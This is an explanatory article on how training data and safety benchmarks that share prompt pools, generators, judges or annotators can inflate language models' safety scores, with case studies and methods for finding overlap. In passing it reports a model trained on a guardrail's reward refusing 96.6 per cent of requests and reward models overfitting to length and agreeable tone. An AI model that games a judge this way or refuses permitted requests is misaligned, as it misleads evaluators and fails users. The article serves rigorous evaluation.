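# Shared origins of alignment training data and safety benchmarks: how they inflate scores, and how to detect and prevent it

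## What it means for training and test data to share an origin

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself teach it to refuse requests for help with a crime. Developers therefore add a second stage, alignment training, in which they adjust the model until it follows instructions and handles harmful requests as they intend. They then measure the result on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for grading the model's responses. The training examples and the benchmark often share an origin, such as the same collection of prompts, the same model that wrote the text, or the same group of people who decided what counts as harmful. A model can then score well for reasons that have little to do with safety, even if its developers never trained it on any test items.

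Much alignment training runs on preference data: pairs of responses to one prompt, with a mark showing which of the two is better. Developers can train the language model on the pairs directly, or they can first build a reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to give any response a numerical score. Write *x* for the prompt, *y⁺* for the better response, *y⁻* for the worse one and *R* for the reward model's score. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less dependent on surface features, works with the margin

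*m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)*,

which is positive when the reward model agrees with the label. A simple test of a reward model counts how often the margin comes out positive on new pairs.

A guardrail model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, and companies use it to filter a chat model's inputs and outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of these models that the Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million examples. The models can also label text as "controversial".

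Language models now do much of the work of building training data and running safety tests. A generator is a model that writes the prompts or responses in a dataset, and a judge is a model that grades responses in an evaluation. One current safety suite, in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, includes HarmBench, a set of harmful requests; WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset with many jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's training); and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. WildGuard, a guardrail model, is the judge for several of these tests.

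### Copies, rewordings and new items from one source

Suppose a benchmark contains the prompt "How do I open my neighbour's garage without a key?" If the training data contain the same sentence, the model has trained on the test item itself. If they contain "What's a way into the garage next door when I haven't got the key?", the model has trained on a reworded copy, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a semantic duplicate.

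Suppose the training data contain neither sentence, but do contain "How do I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" The same generator produced this prompt and the garage prompt from a single instruction to write requests from ordinary people for help with petty wrongdoing. A search for copies would not link the two, because one is about a garage and the other is about messages. But they have the same length, tone and grammar, and reflect the same idea of harm.

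The flatmate prompt is a case of shared provenance without shared items. A dataset's provenance is where it came from: its prompt pool, generator, templates, annotators, labelling rules and filters. Training and test data share provenance when they have at least one of these in common. A same-source test has items that share provenance with the training data, while an independent-source test measures the same property with items that do not. Provenance inflation is the part of a score gain that appears on the same-source test but not on the independent-source test.

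The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment of this form. The Qwen team further trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, using a reward that combined their guardrail's safety judgements with a measure of helpfulness and a penalty for refusals. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set, and the test prompts, 2,000 harmful and 210 benign, came from its evaluation set. The share of responses that WildGuard marked safe rose from 64.7 to 98.1 per cent when the model answered without a reasoning stage. Because WildJailbreak was the only safety test, the experiment cannot show how much of this gain would appear on harmful requests from other sources. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which WildJailbreak's plain prompts seeded the training and its adversarial prompts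 were used for evaluation, but the researchers also tested on HarmBench.

### What a model can learn that is not safety

Training data and a benchmark can share a prompt pool, generator, templates, harm taxonomy, annotators, labelling rules, or judge. Each of these leaves regularities in the data, and a model can learn those regularities instead of the property the benchmark is supposed to measure.

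People who build safety datasets reuse each other's prompts, so the same pool of prompts can end up in several datasets. The DoAnythingNow test in the *Olmo 3* suite wraps jailbreak templates around harmful behaviours adapted from HarmBench, so training on HarmBench's requests would prepare a model for both HarmBench and DoAnythingNow. The prompts in a pool also share a vocabulary. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, contain far more overtly alarming language than real wrongdoers use. A model could learn to refuse in response to the alarming words and so do well on every benchmark that draws on the same pool.

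Text also carries subtler traces of the model that generated it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to identify which model wrote a given text. The classifier was right on 97.1 per cent of the remaining responses, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. A model trained on synthetic text can inherit the idiosyncrasies of the model that wrote it. Such training is common. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) relays the argument that contamination is getting harder to avoid because larger models so often write the training data for smaller ones.

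In safety data, the safe and unsafe examples often have different authors. The Qwen team found that models with safety training rarely produce unsafe text, so it used base models, which have not had that training, to generate unsafe responses for Qwen3Guard's training data. Sun and colleagues could tell a base model in the Qwen2.5 series from its instruction-trained version with 96.8 per cent accuracy. A guardrail could therefore score well by recognising base-model prose, both in training and on any test whose builders obtained their unsafe examples the same way. Such a feature, which lets a model guess an item's label from its origin, is called a source cue. These findings do not show that Qwen3Guard relies on this cue, and the team also included human-written responses and output from several reasoning models.

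Templates and taxonomies shape the whole dataset. A template is a fixed frame into which a generator puts different requests, and a model can learn to refuse the frame regardless of the request inside it. A harm taxonomy is the list of categories that a generator or annotator works from. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) observes that developers typically train and test guardrails under one fixed definition of harm. LlavaGuard, for example, is trained and tested on its own list of nine categories. A model can learn one such definition and still fail when a new customer defines harm differently.

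*UniGuard* (2026) measures the effect on a small scale. The researchers generated extra training data for a guardrail model from the safety policies in the training part of a benchmark called PolicyGuardBench. Adding these data raised the model's score on the test part from 64.78 to 70.26, but brought only minor gains on two other benchmarks, ATBench and DynaBench. The researchers expected this, since the training and test policies belong to the same safety domain. Some of the rise may also come from practice in reading explicit policy text, which would be a real skill, though a narrower one than recognising harm.

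### Annotators and their rules

The idea that a model might learn patterns specific to the people who wrote a dataset is older than safety benchmarks. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding datasets written by paid crowdworkers. In two of them, a few workers wrote most of the questions. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 5,457 examples from 84 annotators, one of whom wrote about a quarter of the examples.

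The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model of the time. When they added the annotator's identity to each example, accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent, with smaller rises on the other two datasets (the one on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant). BERT could also recognise prolific annotators from the text alone, very well on CommonsenseQA and poorly on MNLI, a much larger dataset of sentence pairs. In the test most relevant here, the researchers re-split each dataset so that no annotator appeared in both training and test, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of held-out annotators, though the individual figures are noisy because each group had written only about 1 to 2 per cent of the questions. On the other two datasets, performance dropped in roughly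 half the cases.

A drop like that may simply mean that the held-out annotators wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues checked this by moving 10 to 30 per cent of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were inherently hard, a few examples should make little difference. Accuracy jumped by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely moved on MNLI, which the researchers attributed to the dataset's size and its more even spread of work among annotators. The study is old, and BERT is tiny by present standards, but safety work can still use the study's design, in which the test set comes from people who contributed nothing to the training set.

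Annotators of alignment data often judge text that someone else wrote, and then their labelling rules matter more than their writing style. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much these rules can affect scores. The guardrail's "controversial" verdict can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Switching the largest model from strict to loose lowered its F1 score on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0 and raised it on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 68.8 to 81.3. F1 combines how many harmful items a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The model itself was the same in both modes, and only its match with each benchmark's labelling rules changed. A guardrail trained on labels made under Aegis's rules learns to match the Aegis benchmark from its training data. The report's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which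 also fits the rule to the test.

### The judge, and a caution about cues

In many projects, one language model decides which training responses count as good and another grades the test. If the two are the same model or closely related, training can teach a model to produce what that judge rates highly. Researchers use the term preference leakage for the score inflation that occurs when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. The Qwen team guarded against part of this risk by not using Qwen3Guard, which had supplied the reward, as a grader. But one of the two graders was a version of Qwen3-235B, and another version of Qwen3-235B had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. The experiment also shows how far a judge's ratings can differ from what people want. When Qwen3Guard's verdict was the whole reward, WildGuard rated 100 per cent of the responses safe, but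 the model refused 96.6 per cent of the time.

A model does not necessarily use every cue available to it. Reward models do often overfit to response length and an agreeable tone, as Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. But a pattern can correlate with a label in the data without affecting a model's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for this by finding surface patterns associated with a label, editing them out without changing the meaning, and checking whether a classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI, BERT depended on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the classifier exploited. Dataset builders can also remove some cues in advance. The Qwen team, for example, paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make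 a cake" so that its guardrail would not treat the verb as a sign of danger. Shared provenance therefore makes it possible for a model to score well without being safe, but whether a given model does so has to be measured case by case.

### Why a random split does not help

The usual precaution against an overstated score is to shuffle a dataset, set part of it aside for testing and train on the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out exactly what this buys. For a model *f*, a test set *D* of items *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*, and a measure of error *ℓ*, the score is the average error on the test set:

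*R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)*.

An evaluator wants to know the expected error *R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]*, the average over all the items that the test distribution could produce. The test score is a sound estimate of this error if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. A large random split of a single source can meet all three conditions, and its score is then an accurate, uninflated estimate of the model's error on that source.

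A random split estimates *R_S*, the error on the source, but safety reports usually go on to make a wider claim. Let *R_U* be the error on the requests that real users will send. Doubling the test set makes the estimate of *R_S* more precise but provides no information about the difference between *R_U* and *R_S*. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step to other datasets extrapolation and treat it as a separate inference, which needs its own evidence that performance holds up across related problems and distributions. Researchers in many fields outside safety also make this inference without that evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a survey in which one of the most common kinds of leakage was having samples from a common source in both the training and test sets.

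Their main case is ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark. When other researchers collected a new test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could, established models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse. Those researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were made, rather than to years of tuning to the old test, because newer and more accurate models lost less. If performance falls that much even when the recipe is closely imitated, it could fall further when the generator or taxonomy changes. The ranking of the models barely changed, but safety rankings may be less stable. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training images, whereas two chat models on a safety leaderboard may differ in whether their training data share an origin with the test.

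Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the general point with an old puzzle about induction, in which two hypotheses agree on every case so far but differ on the next. "This model refuses harmful requests" and "this model refuses requests that read like this generator's harmful requests" are such a pair. They agree on every item of a same-source test, so adding items from the same generator can't distinguish them. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the benchmark. The same result can be good evidence about further items from a template but poor evidence about anything else. Provenance inflation likewise depends on what is claimed from the score, so a developer who claims only that a model handles WildJailbreak prompts has not inflated the result.

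### Where shared provenance sits among kinds of contamination

Researchers use "contamination" for any leak that lets a model reach a score by means other than the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these leaks into five types, according to which remedy fails against them. The types are the basis for a disclosure form to accompany published scores.

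| Type | What reaches the model | What closes the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item in any form, including a paraphrase or translation | Keeping the item out of the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Control over sources; items that no single source answers |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Questions still open at the end of the training data |
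| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow, without any one item | Altered items that preserve what the test measures; fresh items from a published generator |
| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Isolation of the test environment; review of the model's actions |

Their central claim is that a private test set prevents only the direct type. A private test on clinical genetics, for instance, may be based on published case reports that web crawls have already collected. A private forecasting question is worthless if the event has already happened and the model was trained on reports of it. An agent with web access can look up answers during the test. New private items can also follow a pattern that the model learned in training, as when a model solves freshly written word problems but fails once someone changes the names and numbers.

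Shared provenance mostly involves this distributional type. The flatmate and garage prompts share a pattern but no content, so keeping the garage prompt secret would make no difference. Angulo and colleagues note that, unlike the direct, derivative and temporal types, the distributional type changes what a score measures and leaves no sign of inflation in the score itself. They set no threshold for it. An evaluator should choose a set of harmless alterations before scoring, such as new names or irrelevant extra clauses, and report the difference between scores on the original and altered items, with its uncertainty. A difference beyond chance is evidence of the problem, though not proof.

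The fit is imperfect in two places. First, their remedies include fresh items from a published generator, which help against a model that has absorbed one fixed set of items. But if the training data also came from that generator, the fresh items share its source, so comparing scores on old and new items will show little difference and give false reassurance. Second, the taxonomy leaves out grading failures that pass no information about the answer to the model. For example, a judge that favors the prose of related models can raise a score without any of the five types being present.

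## Tracing where both datasets came from

The first step in checking a safety score is to record where the training data and the benchmark came from and check whether they share any sources. This provenance record has one row for each dataset or model that contributed material. Each row lists the source of the prompts (including the generator, if a model wrote them), the models that wrote the responses, the labeller, the filter used to select examples, and the date.

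Most of these fields match the kinds of shared origin described in the previous section. The date shows which way material could have moved. A test set from 2022 can end up in training data from 2023, and people who build benchmarks also borrow prompts from older training sets.

The record should go back at least two generations, because the first is often just a list of other compilations. A dataset's parents are the datasets and models that its builders used directly, and its grandparents are whatever went into the parents. If a parent is a language model, its training data is a grandparent, even though nobody copied files from it. Developers rarely publish that data. When they don't, the entry should read "not public", since a reader can take an empty cell to mean there is no link.

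Most of the information about where a dataset came from is in its paper's data collection section or on its download page. Some datasets also have a column naming each example's source, so an evaluator can count how many examples came from each one.

### A benchmark among the training prompts

Sometimes tracing a dataset back one generation is enough to find a shared origin. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a large preference dataset built from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets. Four models from a pool of 17 responded to each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the responses. To cover truthfulness, Cui, Yuan and colleagues included every instruction in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt a model to repeat common human misconceptions. They also valued its reference answers, which make it easier for a labeller to judge whether a response is appropriately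 confident. The benchmark's answer key may therefore have influenced the labels as well.

Cui and colleagues did check for contamination by searching for 13-word sequences shared with AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and the UltraChat test set, and they removed 48 examples. They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly, and they advised users to run their own checks before using the data. The body of the paper lists TruthfulQA among the data's sources, but someone who read only the appendix on contamination could have been reassured.

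The team building Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, noticed the overlap. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that UltraFeedback used TruthfulQA prompts, and they left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback. Nathan Lambert, a member of the team, also reported the overlap on a public leaderboard of open models. Posting as natolambert, in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert named Zephyr-7b-beta as another affected model and warned that the overlap probably gave an unrealistic boost. Someone replied asking for a list of affected models and their sources, and the thread was then closed for inactivity.

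Other developers removed the prompts from the data. In the thread *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user called YodelJudo asked the makers of another model whether it had the same problem, and pointed to two cleaned versions of UltraFeedback, one from the Allen Institute and one from the company Argilla. The thread contains no answer, and neither discussion includes a recomputed score.

The nearest thing to one came the next year from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used Argilla's version of UltraFeedback, which omits the TruthfulQA prompts, but the model's TruthfulQA score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. In a separate run, they trained only on the 811 UltraFeedback examples with TruthfulQA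 prompts, and the score was 55.7, slightly below the starting score.

So a large gain on TruthfulQA does not require the benchmark's own prompts. The run on 811 examples is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because such a small set may barely change a model. Dataset size made a large difference elsewhere in the same study, where 500,000 preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, raised the score to 67.4, but 60,908 pairs left it at 56.2. The size of the boost that Lambert suspected will remain unknown until someone does a run on the complete original UltraFeedback, which would show how much the TruthfulQA prompts add to the rest of the data.

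*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) still describes UltraFeedback as a widely used preference dataset. So a provenance record has to name the exact version, because the name "UltraFeedback" alone doesn't show whether the data includes the benchmark.

### Test prompts that nobody copied

RewardBench is a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to a prompt. In October 2024, a model from the company Skywork AI ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained the model on 81,973 preference pairs from seven public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The maintainers of RewardBench then found some of the benchmark's prompts in the training data. Lambert, one of the maintainers, again writing as natolambert, described the finding in a public note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

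The table below shows part of a provenance record for this case, based on Skywork's paper and Lambert's note. A dash marks a field that neither source covers.

| Dataset or model | Prompts, and generator if any | Response models | Labeller | Filter | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data: Skywork 80K v0.1** | Seven public datasets | As in each parent | As in each parent | Different for each parent | 2024 |
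| Parent: Magpie Ultra (27,785 pairs) | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, from an empty template | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | ArmoRM, a reward model | Top 30% by ArmoRM score for maths and code, top 10% for the rest | 2024 |
| Parent: WildGuardMix (6,709 pairs) | Adversarial prompts made with the WildTeaming framework | Eight models, including GPT-3.5 | Human | Pairs that an earlier Skywork model already ranked correctly | 2024 |
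| Parent: HelpSteer2 (7,221 pairs) | Mostly ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats | Humans and six models | Human | Pairs whose preferred response is rated more helpful | 2024 |
| Grandparent: training data of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | By 2024 |
| **Benchmark: RewardBench** | LLMBar, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, XSTest and others | – | – | – | 2024 |
| Parent: LLMBar | Partly Alpaca, a popular training set | – | – | – | 2023 |
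| Grandparent: Alpaca | – | – | – | – | 2023 |

No dataset in the table appears on both sides. The row for Llama's training data stands out because Llama generated the prompts in Magpie Ultra, and nobody outside Meta can see what Llama was trained on.

Magpie is a method for making a chat model write its own prompts. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, in which one marker opens the user's turn, the user's message follows, and another marker opens the model's turn. Normally a person supplies the message, but with Magpie the researcher supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model has learned to predict what comes next in such conversations, it writes a plausible user message and then responds to it. A researcher can repeat this many thousands of times to build a dataset without collecting any prompts.

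But a model sometimes reproduces messages it memorised from its training data. If one of those messages was a test prompt, it can end up in a new dataset built from the model's output. This can happen even when the dataset's creators have never opened the benchmark and truthfully describe the prompts as synthetic. Lambert wrote of the Skywork case, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated."

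Lambert counted the matches between RewardBench and Skywork's data, treating any shared run of seven or more words as a match.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Maths | 233 |
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | 32 |
| Refusals of offensive requests | 31 |
| XSTest prompts that a model should refuse | 2 |
| LLMBar, five subsets | 36 |
| AlpacaEval, three subsets | 32 |
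| MT-Bench, two subsets | 10 |
| Total | 673 |

Nearly four fifths of the matches are in maths and code, and 65 are in the three subsets that test refusals. The total may include some prompts more than once, because the script behind it checks six of Skywork's sources and counts a RewardBench prompt once for each source with a match. The counts also do not separate Magpie from the other sources. The Magpie prompts that Skywork selected fall into categories such as maths, coding, advice and planning, with none for safety, whereas WildGuardMix consists of adversarial safety prompts. Some or all of the 65 refusal matches could therefore come from WildGuardMix.

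How the prompts got into Magpie Ultra is unknown. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of them, but added that the exact origin of each prompt needed more work. Liu and colleagues repeat this suspicion and call the root cause unclear. Nobody has checked it against Meta's data. The Alpaca rows in the record suggest a more innocent explanation. LLMBar took some of its prompts from Alpaca, so if Meta trained on Alpaca too, Llama could reproduce LLMBar prompts even if Meta had never used a benchmark. A seven-word match may also be a coincidence, particularly in coding exercises with a standard opening. Lambert's note includes some long and unmistakable matches, such as a request to play a variant of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, but it does not give their source within Skywork's data. They could have come from the human-written chats in HelpSteer2.

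Skywork responded by removing the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and releasing the result as version 0.2. This reduced the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but 460 of the 673 RewardBench matches remained because the other sources still contained similar material. Liu and colleagues regard the remaining matches as scattered and probably harmless.

They then retrained both of their reward models on the reduced data, and the average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. The safety scores also rose, from 90.6 to 92.7 and from 92.0 to 93.0 respectively. When they removed every match from every source, the results hardly changed.

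If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them, but it did not. One likely reason is that the overlap was in the prompts and not in the preferences. The Magpie pairs contain Llama's responses, ranked by ArmoRM, whose preferences may not agree with RewardBench's. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs trained the model toward preferences that conflict with the benchmark. However, the comparison between versions 0.1 and 0.2 may not isolate the effect of removing these pairs, because Liu and colleagues mention early stopping on held-back Magpie pairs only for the retrained models. The removal also covered only pairs with matching prompts. About 22,800 Magpie Ultra pairs from the same generator and labeller stayed in the training data, and the comparison doesn't measure what the model gained from them.

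Liu and colleagues ran the same script on other datasets and found 2,394 matching prompts in Nectar and 15,349 in a collection of about 700,000 pairs. Other developers had used both datasets to train reward models listed on the same leaderboard. On the leaderboard, RewardBench's maintainers flagged the models they knew had been trained on the Skywork data.

### Sibling datasets

The record is often much easier to read because the training set and the test set came from one pipeline. Every field then lists the same sources for both sets. Their builders usually split the data at random, so a test score measures performance only on data from those sources.

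PKU-SafeRLHF-30K is a preference dataset from the research group PKU-Alignment, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, with labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset both to train and to evaluate a new method, as several earlier papers had done. Before training, the method swaps the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe.

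The shared origin extends beyond the data split to the models. Kim and colleagues started with a version of Alpaca-7B from PKU-Alignment and first fine-tuned it on the same dataset. The two models that scored the results automatically, one for helpfulness and one for harm, also came from PKU-Alignment. On this test, about 97 per cent of SafeDPO's responses counted as harmless.

Kim and colleagues also ran three checks that each replaced part of this arrangement. The first two kept the test prompts but changed the grader. GPT-4 graded responses to the prompts and found them all harmless. Five human annotators labelled responses to 100 of the test questions, giving SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, compared with 0.43 for the starting model. The third check used XSTest, whose prompts come from elsewhere, with GPT-5.1 as the grader. SafeDPO's responses to the 200 unsafe prompts were all harmless,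 compared with 86 per cent for the best competing method.

The safety gain therefore also held on different prompts, and nothing here suggests that the shared origin produced it. On XSTest, however, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4 per cent of the harmless prompts, while no other method refused more than 4 per cent. The main metrics had not measured this drawback.

The helpfulness results held up less well. PKU-Alignment's reward model rated SafeDPO well above the starting model. It gave SafeDPO 4.86 on a scale where the starting model is 0 and a model trained purely for helpfulness is 10. Human annotators rated the starting model more helpful, at 0.868 against 0.499 for SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the dataset's criteria for helpfulness, which differed from the ones they gave their annotators. If so, the reward model had learned a labelling rule from the dataset.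 That may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4, which has no such connection to the dataset, also gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 tends to count safety as helpfulness.

Datasets with different names can also share an origin. The WildTeaming framework produced both WildJailbreak and the adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guardrail model WildGuard. The Qwen team's experiment, described earlier, relied on both WildJailbreak and WildGuard. A record that listed only those names would not show that WildJailbreak and some of WildGuard's training data both came from WildTeaming.

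### What a check for identical prompts leaves open

Some papers include a statement about contamination, and a provenance record helps readers judge how much that statement covers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It presents a fine-tuning method that links a model's internal signal for harmful content to its internal signal for refusal, so that one triggers the other. The training data combined harmful prompts from the training set of Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence, with harmless prompts from UltraChat. The test used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, disguised with four jailbreak methods: PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack.

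Their statement is more specific than most. It covers three comparisons:

- The Circuit Breakers data contain no prompts from the four jailbreak test sets.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which they used to train a rival method and a combined version of their own, overlaps with the tests in topic but not in exact prompts.
- UltraChat has nothing in common with the two tests of unnecessary refusal, by construction.

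All of this can be true even if the training and test data share an origin. The jailbreak methods rewrite a plain request as a persuasive appeal, a story or a piece of code. If the training data contained one of JailbreakBench's requests in its plain form, the disguised version would look quite different, so the training data would still contain no prompt from the test sets. The useful comparison is between the training prompts and the original requests, and the statement does not mention it.

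The list also leaves out AdvBench. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful prompts from it to locate the signals for harm and refusal inside the model, and they repeated the measurement every 200 training steps. AdvBench therefore influenced the training throughout, though it was not part of the training corpus in the usual sense. This matters if some of JailbreakBench's behaviours came from AdvBench, because the method would then have had contact with test material by a route that the statement omits. A provenance record would have a row for JailbreakBench's sources, and filling in that row would settle the question.

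This doubt affects some of the main results more than others. Chua and colleagues measured the success of attacks on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. HARC lowered the average on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.430 to 0.092, but some of that drop could reflect a shared origin between the Circuit Breakers prompts and the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered the average to 0.157. Any advantage from those prompts should have helped both models, so the difference between 0.157 and 0.092 is better evidence for HARC than the whole drop from 0.430. This comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from the AdvBench prompts, because ordinary fine-tuning did not use them.

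## Searching the training data for overlap

A provenance record shows which datasets could share items with a benchmark. To find out whether they do, an evaluator has to search the training data, which is possible only if the developer has published it. The evaluator looks first for shared wording and then for similar meaning. A language model then labels the most similar pairs, and people check a sample of its labels.

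To see what each step adds, suppose again that the benchmark contains "How do I open my neighbour's garage without a key?" and the training data contain "What's a way into the garage next door when I haven't got the key?"

### Shared wording

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Lambert's search of the Skywork data, for example, looked for shared runs of seven words. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the models that succeeded Tülu 2, sets out a stricter rule. A token in a test prompt *t* counts as matched if it lies within a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training prompt *s*. The test prompt overlaps with *s* if

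*(matched tokens in t) / (all tokens in t) > 0.5*.

The Tülu 3 team compared only prompts, because developers often replace the responses in a dataset with newly generated ones. Their rule catches exact and lightly edited copies, such as a maths problem with new numbers. It misses the garage pair, which has no two consecutive words in common.

Searching for shared n-grams can miss copies of short prompts and can also match short prompts that differ in meaning. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench's direct requests average about 18 tokens and that the shortest has six. A prompt of *L* tokens contains *L − n + 1* n-grams, so an 18-token request has eleven runs of eight tokens and only six runs of thirteen, another common choice. A six-token request has none of either, so the search can never flag it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026)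 therefore added a check for exact matches. It also found that the eight-token rule sometimes paired a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The rule would pair "Give me step-by-step instructions on how to make a cake" with the same request for a bomb, for example, because the first nine words are identical.

Someone has to read the matches to tell which are real overlap. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports the results of reading all 73 test items with matches, none of them from the model's safety benchmarks. Of these, 26 were legal boilerplate, which is the same wherever it is quoted. Another 23 were old exam questions that websites had republished, and five were coincidences involving well-known culture or literature. Only 19 were real overlap between datasets.

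### Similar meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity,

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*,

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The evaluator embeds every training prompt and retrieves the nearest ones to each test prompt. The garage pair would probably come out close together. But "How do I open my garage when the remote's battery is dead?" might be just as close, and it is harmless.

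The Tülu 3 team tried embeddings but went back to n-grams because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a chat model for cybersecurity, shows the size of the problem by comparing four ways of searching public training sets. The table gives the percentage of benchmark items that each search flagged. For the last column, a language model checked the embedding matches.

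| Training data | Benchmark | Exact match | 8-gram | Embedding | Model-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K (school maths) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 82.99 | 4.4 |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval (coding) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 46.3 |
| Open-Platypus | MATH (competition maths) | 97.80 | 42.78 | 99.78 | 91.0 |

Nearly all the embedding matches on GSM8K were false alarms, but the check confirmed almost half of those on HumanEval. The Tülu 3 team had already used its eight-token rule to clean a coding dataset that overlapped with 70.7 per cent of HumanEval, so a second search of the same kind unsurprisingly found nothing. Open-Platypus openly includes problems from MATH, yet the 8-gram search flagged fewer than half as many as exact matching did. Evaluators therefore still need to run the simple search, even if they plan to run a more sophisticated one later.

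The right similarity threshold also depends on the subject. The cybersecurity team raised theirs from 0.75 to 0.8 because texts about security resemble each other anyway. *Intent Laundering* warns that similarity scores for safety prompts can also be uniformly high, and therefore uninformative, because so many of the prompts begin with the same words.

*StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents that use software tools, compares how similar the test items are to the training data with how similar the training items are to each other. If the two figures are about the same, the test items may well come from the same source as the training data, even if none are duplicates. The developers found little overlap in the instructions but more in the tool descriptions. Similarity alone could not show whether this affected the scores, so they also trained a model on filtered data,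 and it did not do systematically worse.

### Labelling the closest pairs

In the third step, a language model classifies how the two items in each retrieved pair are related. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Their judge model assigned labels such as "exact", "equivalent", "subset" (the test item is a special case of the training item), "superset" (the training item covers only part of the test item) and "unrelated". It should label the garage pair "equivalent" and the dead remote "unrelated". The flatmate prompt would also count as unrelated, so even a perfect search for duplicates would miss the shared generator.

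This definition is harder to apply to refusals than to coding problems. A model might learn to refuse the garage prompt from almost any example of refusing to help a burglar, and then much of a safety dataset would count as a duplicate. Evaluators need to set a narrower rule in advance. For instance, two prompts might count as duplicates only if the information requested, the intended act and the kind of victim are all the same.

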